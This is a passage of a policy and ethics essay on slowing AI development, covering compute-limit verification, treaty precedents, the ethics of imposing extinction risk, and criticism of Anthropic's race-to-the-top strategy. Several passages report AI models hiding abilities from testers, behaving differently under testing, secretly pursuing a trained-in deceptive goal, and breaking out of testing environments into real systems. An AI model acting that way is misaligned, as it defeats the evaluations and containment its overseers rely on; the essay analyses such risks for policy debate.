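Whether a limit protects the leaders depends mostly on its design. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another, and a new rule stops both at the level the leader has just reached. After six months the follower has caught up, and the leader has lost its whole advantage. But if the rule limits each company to the compute it already has, the company with the most compute keeps its advantage for as long as the rule lasts.

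Some supporters of a slowdown want to reduce the leading companies' power. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. thezvi notes that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and does not want new regulation to weaken companies' liability for harm. A company that only wanted protection would have little reason to ask for either.

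Le Pogam's suspicion is still a good reason not to let Anthropic or OpenAI draft the rules alone. But we cannot infer from it whether AI is dangerous, because a company could profit from a slowdown that the public also needed.

### How much an American slowdown could do without China

In September, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and none had a clear answer. She thinks the demand to "get ahead first" could become a permanent excuse not to slow down, because people who fear China can always find new evidence that it is catching up.

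ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American models to learn from and methods to copy. An American slowdown would leave China less to copy, so the article concludes that the United States may not need an agreement before regulating its own companies.

Lifland still wants an agreement, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

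### What inspectors would count

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed an agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, but people could keep using current AI applications. The two governments do not trust each other, so much of the proposal concerns verification.

The amount of computation in a training run is the easiest thing to limit, because large runs need many chips. Take a run at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. A typical AI chip from 2023 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and companies get perhaps 40% of that in practice. The time needed is:

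days = 10²⁶ / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

The run takes about 29 days with 100,000 chips, about 290 days with 10,000, and almost eight years with 1,000. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore have to hide either many chips or a very long project. A hundred thousand such chips draw roughly 150 megawatts, so they need a large building, cooling equipment and a power supply that satellites and electricity records could reveal.

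Inspectors could start with the factories, since very few companies can make advanced chips. They could record each chip's serial number, visit data centres to confirm that the chips were there, and investigate any that had disappeared. Chips a country acquired before the agreement would be harder to find.

Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. A data centre can run a model for customers one day and train a forbidden one the next. A developer could keep a log of its training runs, and inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of the work to see if they got the same results. But they would need access to the developer's code and data, which companies would want to keep from competitors and governments would want to keep from foreign spies. Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up work on verification technology now, so that it will be ready if they need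 an agreement.

A limit on research would be much harder to verify than a limit on training. Much research consists of small experiments that need few chips, and people can think of better algorithms without using any. As algorithms improve, an equally dangerous model might need only 10²⁵ calculations, which 10,000 chips could perform in a month. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the training limit, or it would gradually stop preventing anything.

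The AI Futures Project's plan would also rely on what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The threat of losing its computers might deter a country from cheating, but a false alarm about a hidden data centre could lead to a military attack.

### What gene splicing and missiles can teach

Supporters of a slowdown often cite the moratorium on gene splicing, which scientists organised without inspectors. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they might, among other risks, create bacteria that resisted antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. About 140 of them met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced most of the moratorium with precautions that matched the danger of each experiment. The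 US government issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them when the research turned out to be safer than many had feared.

This shows that researchers can hold back from promising work before anyone is hurt. It also shows the value of stopping for a purpose, since the scientists used the time to agree on laboratory precautions and knew roughly what they needed before they could restart.

The scientists who paused some gene-splicing experiments gave up far less than AI developers would by halting their research. Most worked at universities and depended on public grants, which governments could withhold. The gene-splicing industry barely existed, and no company had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to equipment. The scientists also postponed only a few kinds of experiment, rather than the main work of their field. Their pause is therefore a better precedent for briefly delaying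 risky uses of a new model than for stopping frontier research for years.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a better test of whether enemies can check on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each side could inspect the other's bases at short notice. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah.

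The factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile, part of which looked like part of a banned one. The Americans therefore had to check what left the gates, and sometimes used X-rays to see inside the containers. AI inspectors would face a similar difficulty, because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. But an inspector can measure a missile's length and diameter, and can't tell by looking at two identical chips which one is training a dangerous model. The missile treaty was also a complete ban, so a single banned missile was proof of cheating. Finding a chip would not be, because a limit on training would allow millions of chips to stay in use.

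The United States and the Soviet Union started negotiating the INF Treaty in 1981 and signed it six years later. Negotiators of an AI agreement may have much less time, since many forecasters expect AI to take over most AI research within a year or two. The two countries had also built most of the banned missiles before they agreed to give them up, whereas an AI agreement would have to work before anyone built a superintelligence.

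The factory inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the accusation. The American and Chinese governments have gone no further on AI than a hotline for reporting incidents, which the White House took steps to set up in September 2026.

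## Whether anyone may expose everyone to the risk

Until governments agree on a limit, a company that continues frontier research may be risking the lives of people all over the world who have no say in its decisions. A few scientists and officials were in a similar position in July 1945, when the United States set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that the heat might make nitrogen in the air fuse, which would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere burned. He took the problem to Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical work, and to other colleagues, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

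In a report dated August 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the reasons for concluding that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. Even when they deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts, the losses were always greater, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. But they ended by acknowledging that their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, which made further work "highly desirable".

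Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, sees a similarity between that ending and OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. Outside testers had examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and OpenAI reported that it was "probably not yet capable" of doing so. The company released the model while stating that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

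In both cases a few people went ahead despite some doubt, and hardly anyone else had a say. The similar wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because "these risks" in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) include hate speech, breaches of privacy and cyberattacks as well as self-copying. The physicists also published their report a year after the test, so only earlier calculations could have reassured anyone beforehand.

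A more important difference is that the physicists could calculate from well-tested laws, while AI developers have no equation that shows whether a model will escape control. The campaigner and physicist Max Tegmark has urged them to estimate the chance anyway, as the physicist Arthur Compton supposedly did before Trinity. Tegmark's own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). Häggström refuses to offer a calculation because he thinks the uncertainties are so large that it would add nothing of substance to the argument.

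Compton's own number is a poor model. He reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the chance turned out to be slightly lower. The physicist Kent found no calculation that could have produced such a figure (*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, 2003). Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

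Physicists can also get real calculations wrong. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that the designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. But unlike bombs, some AI models behave differently when they are being tested. And the Trinity test left the atmosphere intact, which was good evidence that similar bombs would too, whereas a safe AI release is much weaker evidence about a more capable successor.

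Suppose a company could run an AI project that has a 1% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise bring large benefits, such as cures for most diseases. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as in the Second World War. Whether the company may go ahead could depend on the expected benefit, on the consent of the people exposed, or on whether it could justify the risk to each of them.

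### Expected benefit

To compare expected deaths with economic gains, economists use the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use a value of about that size. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that, at this rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's US economic output per person, about $85,000.

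The project could still pass easily. $100,000 spread over 40 years of remaining life is $2,500 a year, or about 4.5% of what the average American consumes. If the project made people better off by more than that every year for the rest of their lives, the expected benefit would exceed the expected harm.

This calculation favors the project because the $10 million figure comes from choices about small risks, and people want more compensation for each extra point of risk as the danger grows. Few would accept any sum for certain death. It also ignores people not yet born. As a check, Kent suggests asking whether we would accept the same expected number of deaths if they were certain. Many people who would dismiss a 1% risk would refuse a project that was sure to kill 80 million.

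Accepting the risk once does not mean accepting it repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI, and puts his own at 2%. He reasons that AI might save humanity from other mortal dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If 69 projects each carried an independent 1% risk, extinction would be more likely than not.

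A project that passes the test may also be more dangerous than it needs to be. Jones takes it for granted that somebody will develop AI, and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. In his main example, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones values the remaining life of an average person at that point at about 120 years of consumption, so removing the half percentage point would be worth 0.6 years of GDP. Spending on safety is worthwhile if:

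share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove × years available × value of removing it > 1

Here the result is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk were only 0.1%, the result would be 0.3 and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, or about $2.4 trillion a year for the United States, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. When he gave some weight to future generations, the average rose to 18.4%. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3%.

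In an earlier model, from 2024, Jones asked whether to develop AI at all if it would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. Growth alone justifies only a limited risk, because extra money matters less to people who already have plenty. Extra years of life keep their value much better, and Jones was surprised to find that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality.

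### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. His reason is that about 170,000 people already die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die too.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, would raise life expectancy if:

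(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, far above the project's 1%. Even if success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Developers can usually delay a launch rather than cancel it, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. In his basic timing model, one person in 40 dies during each year of delay and misses the benefits. Waiting is worthwhile only while it lowers the risk by more than about 2.4 percentage points a year. If the risk starts at 20% and halves each year, the best time to launch is after about two and a half years, when the risk has fallen to 3.4%. If it starts at 1%, any delay does more harm than good unless safety research can remove more than nine-tenths of the risk within a year.

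But Bostrom's model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives people of every age the same chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The real number is about 62 million, or 0.8% of the population. At that rate, a one-year delay to the project with a 1% risk of killing everyone would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk to below 0.2%. A six-week delay would lose about 7 million lives and would need to lower the risk by 0.09 percentage points. Even these figures are right only if the project would have prevented every death from its first day, but new treatments take years to test and many people die of diseases that doctors can already cure.

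Bostrom would move quickly until companies had built AGI, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers would learn fastest from the real system. He warns that a pause could drive research into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance dangerously fast when it ended.

In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he has fewer years left than the average person, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should want acceleration more than most people do.

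Much of the disagreement is about whose lives count. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who are already alive. Critics objected in the online discussion of the paper that people also care about their children and the survival of the world. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of ethics and would not endorse it as the whole. Kent roughly estimates that 10¹⁷ people could live on Earth in the next billion years. If each counted as much as a person alive today, a year's delay would be worth 62 million deaths even if it lowered the risk of extinction by only one in a billion.

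Counting future people does not always favour a long wait, because humanity might destroy itself in some other way first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs that danger against the risk from AI, and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could be rational for humanity.

### Consent

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who arrives at a drawbridge as it begins to rise. He could jump the gap and save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. He asks his passengers, who can say no even if he thinks they are being timid. Häggström points out that Sam Altman has asked almost none of the 8 billion people whose lives he may be risking.

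A doctor must explain an operation's dangers to the patient and get her agreement. This rule of informed consent is hard to apply to a project that affects everyone. If each person could refuse, a single objector could stop anything from a power station to a vaccine factory. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that an arrangement people cannot refuse should not be called informed consent. Using a chatbot does not amount to consent either, because a customer who deletes her account is still exposed to the risk of extinction.

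A vote is the obvious substitute for everyone's consent. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, which would mean much more than an opinion poll. But people who lose an election usually accept the result partly because they may win the next one, and extinction would remove that chance. That is a good reason to require more than a bare majority, as many countries do for changes to their constitutions.

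In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would do it safely, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The passage quoted in that paper does not specify how strong the public support must be or which public must give it.

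If only Americans voted, nearly everyone exposed to the risk would have no say. Other countries could agree to the risk through a treaty, and might reasonably ask for a share of the benefits in return. But a dictator who signed the treaty could hardly claim to have his people's consent, and requiring every country to agree would give each one a veto.

More than a quarter of the people exposed are children. Parents can agree to dangerous surgery for a child when it is her best chance of survival, so Bostrom's comparison may suit a dying child. A healthy ten-year-old can expect to live about 60 more years, so she can wait for a safer operation. Bostrom accepts that young people can tolerate longer delays than the old and the sick. A parent who votes with her child in mind should therefore accept less risk than she would for herself alone.

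Future people cannot consent to the risk, and philosophers disagree about whether extinction would wrong people who would then never exist. Kent thinks it would be a loss both to them and to us, because we would have no successors, but concedes that both ideas raise difficulties. British radiation policy avoids the puzzle by giving people at any time in the future at least as much protection as people alive now.

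Consent usually governs what others may do to us, not what they must do for us. A patient can refuse an operation, but she has no right to make a company look for a cure in a way that endangers her neighbours. On this view, a company can stop its own AI research without anyone's permission, even though cancer patients have not consented to the delay. A government needs legal authority to force companies to stop, as it does for any other restriction.

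### Justifying the risk to each person

Even a fair vote could let a majority impose a terrible risk on a few people for its own convenience. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism rules this out. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that would allow it. He compares people's objections one by one, so many small gains can't be added up to outweigh one person's large loss. In his best-known example, a technician trapped in a television station is suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon argues that we should rescue him however many people are watching.

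This seems to forbid many ordinary activities. Aeroplanes occasionally crash and kill people on the ground. If we compare a victim's death with each passenger's convenience, the victim has much the stronger objection, so flying would be wrong, and so would driving. Scanlon replies that a ban on all risky activities would cost everyone too much, including the possible victims, so people may take risks if they also take reasonable precautions. Some other contractualists compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. By that comparison, almost everybody gains from a world with aeroplanes if the chance of being hit by one is tiny enough.

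Hansson gives a more specific answer in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because motorists endanger one another under the same rules, and even people who never drive benefit from food delivered by lorry.

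A 1% risk of death is large but not absurd compared with the risk from road accidents, which kill about 40,000 Americans a year, or one in 8,500. The AI project would impose about 85 years' worth of that danger on everyone. Somebody might reasonably accept that risk in exchange for a cure for cancer. But the company's owners could make billions while a farmer in Chad carried the same risk and perhaps waited decades for the cure. The farmer has no way to expose the owners to a similar risk in return. To satisfy Hansson, the company would have to show that the farmer could expect to gain too.

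Anyone who exposes everyone to the risk would also need to have taken reasonable precautions. If waiting six months would halve the risk, going ahead now would be hard to justify to a healthy child.

Some safety rules already limit the risk to each person. When Kent wrote, British policy required that a nuclear waste site pose less than a one-in-100,000 chance per year of serious harm to the people most exposed. Operators also had to keep trying to reduce the risk until it was below one in a million. A 1% risk spread over ten years is about one in 1,000 per year, a hundred times the one-in-100,000 limit.

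Kent thinks the limit for a global catastrophe should be far stricter than the limit for a waste site, because a failure there might kill only about five people. To keep the expected number of deaths equally low, the chance of killing everyone would have to be below about one in a million billion per year. Kent answers the objection that such a rule would stop progress by saying that nobody has shown this, and that governments could reconsider the rule if it proved impossible to apply. That reply is more convincing for particle colliders, his main subject, than for AI, where no developer could come close to proving that the risk was so low.

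Comparing objections one person at a time also ignores whether everyone would die together. Each person faces the same 1% chance of death whether the project has a 1% chance of killing everybody or is certain to kill 80 million people chosen by lottery. Most people would think the risk of extinction was worse, because extinction would leave nobody to continue anything humanity had begun. A contractualist can partly account for this, since in an extinction each victim would also lose her children and everything she hoped to leave behind. But this leaves out the value of future people's own lives.

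People who will die this year can object to a delay, and they have as much at stake as the people whom the project might kill. Their objection counts for less if killing people is worse than failing to save them, as most of us think it is. We would not let a surgeon endanger a ward of healthy people to save one who was dying. A delay still needs a reason, though a weaker one than the project does. If a government stopped research for ten years with no plan for using the time, the dying could justly complain.

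### When nobody knows the probability

No one can reliably put the risk of a real project at 1%. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, including one caused by people misusing AI, at 10% to 25%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the chance of extinction above 95%, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Sceptics such as LeCun dismiss the danger.

Somebody who judges by expected benefit can average the possibilities. If she is 90% sure that there is no danger and thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is 10%, she should treat the project as having a 1% risk. A small chance that the pessimists are right can therefore determine whether she should go ahead. It can also be worth finding out more before deciding. In one of Bostrom's models, the decision-maker does not know at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and runs safety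 tests as the system improves. The best policy is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

This works only if the tests are informative. Häggström doubts that current ones are, because a capable model might hide its abilities from its testers. The testers also have to run the model before they know whether running it is safe.

People can consent to a danger that nobody has measured, as patients do when they join the first trial of a drug. But they must know how uncertain the risk is. If a project's developers tell voters the risk is 1% but privately think it might be 25%, voters who approve the project because of that figure have not consented to the risk.

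To justify a risk to the people exposed, a developer must have made a serious effort to find out how large it is. Kent proposes a stricter test, which is that if scientists can show only that a risk is below some limit, we should ask whether we would accept it at that limit. Before a particle collider opened on Long Island in 2000, one group of physicists calculated that the chance of its destroying the Earth was below one in 50 million, and called this safe. With 6 billion people alive, that limit allowed for 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubts that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The true risk was probably zero, but the calculation alone did not prove it.

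AI developers cannot offer even that kind of limit. Häggström would require them to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. But nobody can prove a new technology completely safe, so somebody must still decide how much evidence is enough.

### Who would have standing to decide

If only the expected benefit matters, the decision should go to whoever will estimate it most accurately and act on the answer. AI companies know the most about their models, but they have the most to gain and would bear only a small share of the harm. Kent wants society to agree on acceptable limits before a dangerous project is proposed, and experts with no stake in the project to take part in the debate. An independent agency could do this.

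Good judgement does not by itself give anyone the right to decide for others. A doctor usually knows more than her patient but still may not operate without consent. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains that the philosopher Daniel Viehoff rejects the idea that expertise confers political authority, though he does not deny that experts know more.

If imposing a risk requires consent, the people exposed to it must decide, in practice through representatives they can remove. Congress could accept a risk for Americans but not for Indians or Brazilians, so a project that endangered everyone would need an international agreement. Neither the president nor a company's shareholders could authorise it alone. The agreement would also need to include some protection for children and future people, who cannot vote.

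If the risk must be justifiable to each person, the farmer in Chad has standing to object too. He would be entitled to an answer from somebody with the power to stop the project, but not to a veto, because his objection might be unreasonable. An international regulator or court could give that answer, with advocates appointed to speak for children and future generations. Altman and Amodei could give evidence but not judge, because they would be ruling on objections to their own companies' conduct.

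## How responsibility divides among many decision-makers

If an AI company's risky research led to a disaster, thousands of people would have helped to cause it. Investors would have paid for the chips, engineers built the model, directors approved the training run and officials left it legal. Most of them could truthfully say that the disaster would probably have happened without them.

When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this as the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), with governments in mind. He preferred to judge each person by what she contributed, and by whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He thought it was a mistake to put all the blame on the person at the top, whose subordinates may have hidden the facts, or to blame everyone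 equally, which treats an official who fought a bad policy like the one who wrote it.

Suppose a tester at an AI company notices that a model hides some of its abilities. Her manager leaves this out of a summary to keep it short, and the directors read the summary and approve the model's release. The tester could not stop the release, and the directors, who could have, did not know about the danger. By Thompson's method, the manager deserves some blame for leaving out the warning. The directors may deserve some too, if they never asked to hear from testers directly.

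### When a machine does something unexpected

The problem of many hands, in which there are too many people to blame, differs from the problem the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A machine that learns may do something its makers neither intended nor could have predicted. It seems unfair to blame the makers and pointless to blame the machine, so there may be nobody to blame.

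People can foresee a type of harm without foreseeing each case. Suppose a company knows that its AI agents do something dangerous in one task out of 100,000. If customers give them 10 million tasks, the company should expect about 100 dangerous incidents. It can't defend itself by saying that it did not know which tasks would cause them.

AI developers often say that they don't fully understand their models. That makes it harder to blame them for failing to prevent a particular action by a model, but easier to blame them for deploying it before they understood it better. Matthias's responsibility gap exists only if the makers could not reasonably have known that they were creating that type of danger. A researcher who improved neural networks in the 1980s has a much better excuse than an executive who trains a frontier model today.

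Ignorance is a good excuse only for somebody who has made a reasonable effort to find out, so executives who deny the danger do not automatically bear less blame than those who admit it. If LeCun ran a frontier company and it caused a catastrophe, his sincere belief that this was impossible would be a good excuse only if he had made that effort. An executive who avoids commissioning tests because he might not like the results is to blame for his ignorance as well as for the harm.

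### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. In 2021 several of its employees left to found Anthropic, intending it to be safer. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. These founders had different motives, but each new company added to the competition.

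A company that justifies its work in this way has to believe that:

- others would build the technology anyway;
- it would build the technology more safely than they would;
- its own entry does not speed up the race enough to cancel that benefit;
- doing less harm than somebody else excuses it for taking part.

A simpler case shows what each of these beliefs requires. A haulage company offers a driver a job dumping 100 barrels of toxic waste in a river. She plans to dump 80 and secretly take the other 20 to a treatment plant. If she refuses, the company will look for another driver, who would dump all 100.

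Her plan helps only if the company is more than 80% likely to find that other driver. If the chance is 70%, her refusal leads to 70 barrels in the river on average, fewer than the 80 she would dump.

AI companies were harder to replace when the industry was smaller. There might have been one fewer frontier company if Anthropic's founders had not left OpenAI in 2021, but if Anthropic closed now, rivals would probably hire its engineers and rent its computers. The excuse that others would do the work anyway is therefore stronger for a company staying in the industry now than it was for one joining earlier.

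Even a company that is certain another would replace it may still be to blame for the harm it does. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him, so neither shooter left him worse off than the other alone would have. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm. He defined the group responsible as the smallest one whose members could have avoided the harm by all acting differently. If several AI companies would each have caused the same catastrophe, they cannot all escape blame by arguing that another would have caused it anyway.

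The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for harm done by a project they intentionally join, regardless of how much difference they make individually. More than a thousand aircraft bombed Dresden in February 1945, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had been absent. Kutz thinks every crew member is still accountable for the destruction. His principle applies easily to an engineer who helps train her company's next model, but less easily to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are competing rather than working together. Parfit's principle covers them better because it does not require the people who do harm to share a plan.

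The driver also has to be right that she would do less damage. Once she has the job, her boss may want the lorry back early, leaving her no time to visit the treatment plant. An AI company has to predict how careful it will be after years of competition, which is much harder than counting barrels. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems. Good intentions did not keep Anthropic's models under control, though this does not show that the two companies are equally careful.

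Suppose the haulage company hires her and keeps the other driver too. Now 180 barrels go into the river, and the 20 she keeps out hardly matter. A new AI company is more like a second driver than a replacement for the first. In one defence of Anthropic, mentioned earlier, the chance of things going well is 80% if Anthropic builds advanced AI and 60% if somebody else does. But if Anthropic is one of three equally matched companies, it has only a one-in-three chance of building it first, so its presence raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. If the extra competition lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than about 7 percentage points whichever company is first, the world would be better off without Anthropic.

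In Gan's model, adding a third company to a race between two raised the chance of catastrophe by 22 points, from 53% to 75%. The model assumes that all companies are equally careful, so it leaves out what a safer company might contribute. Still, the harm is more than three times the gain in the example. To justify joining such a race, a company would probably need to make its rivals safer too.

Suppose the driver is right about everything, and her plan does keep 20 barrels out of the river. In a similar case that Parfit discussed, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y then saves somebody else's life by doing something that also kills the poisoned man, immediately and painlessly. Parfit blames X alone, because the man would not have died if X had not poisoned him.

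Anthropic's supporters see it as doing the best it can in a dangerous situation that others created. But OpenAI's founders saw themselves the same way, with Google as the company that had created the danger. A company can use this defence only if it would have stayed out of the race had the others done so. If the same is true of its rivals, the defence cannot clear them all.

Under Kutz's stricter principle, the driver still has to answer for the 80 barrels, though she may have made the best choice available. She should warn people who drink from the river and help the police stop the dumping, even if she loses her job. Similarly, an AI company that builds dangerous models as the lesser evil should tell the public about the danger and support a rule that would stop both it and its rivals. It should also stop building the models if it finds that doing so no longer reduces the harm.

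### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders claim to make their rivals safer. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" was to succeed commercially while building carefully, so that companies would compete on safety. In November, Amodei added that how a company builds AI matters enormously when many others can build it.

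Anthropic also wanted to build advanced models so that it could study them. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, Hubinger planned in 2023 to make a version of Claude that would secretly try to say "paperclip" as often as possible, and then see whether standard training removed the deception. Researchers need access to a capable model to do such an experiment, but they may not need the most capable one, and they don't need to sell it.

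Some former employees no longer believe in the race to the top. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and left in about August 2026. Zarkesh (2026) wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the company was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause its own capability research under certain conditions.

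Zarkesh doesn't think his colleagues were insincere. If they believe Anthropic is the safest company, anything that makes it fall behind looks dangerous, including a safety measure. This belief also gives them a reason to think badly of their competitors, because the more they trusted OpenAI, the harder it would be to justify racing against it. Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to think that work he was proud of might have made the world worse.

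He thinks Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier and by pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. It also helped Chinese companies, which trained their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. But he credits Anthropic for its safety research, its work with politicians and its decision to delay training. His letter is strong evidence about how people at Anthropic reason, though he could not observe how fast OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic.

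*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts how Amodei defended Anthropic's record against a similar criticism from the AI policy campaigner Nathan Calvin. Calvin's evidence that Anthropic was racing included its huge spending on automated AI research, in which Claude led 26% of development tasks, and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model, strictly filtering biology questions and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. thezvi agrees that these decisions were costly but suspects other considerations forced several of them.

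Both lists can be accurate, because a company can take more care over each model than its rivals do and still increase the danger by making everyone produce models faster.

Jacob Coxon made the most widely read attack on this reasoning when he resigned on 8 September 2026. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated into Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken the danger to civilisation to heart. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon thought it arrogant for a private company to make that bet for everyone unless it was extraordinarily confident that no better course was available. He was hopeful that the American companies could agree to slow down.

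Hubinger replied that Coxon was "correct" about the danger but that Anthropic was "trying its best" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Two current Anthropic employees also agreed with Coxon in public, AP reported. Coxon and Hubinger therefore agree about much of the danger but disagree about whether it is better to stay at Anthropic. Hubinger can do alignment research that Coxon no longer can, but his presence may also reassure colleagues who would otherwise have doubts.

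Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared that people under pressure to race would later have to cut corners. His resignation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had already behaved recklessly. It is better evidence of his sincerity, because he left before his shares would have started to vest at six months.

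The resignation of Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, reveals less about the race. According to Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Sharma wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but he did not say what they had set aside. Landymore points out that people who resign may also want to clear their own names or promote a new company, although Sharma said he hoped to study poetry.

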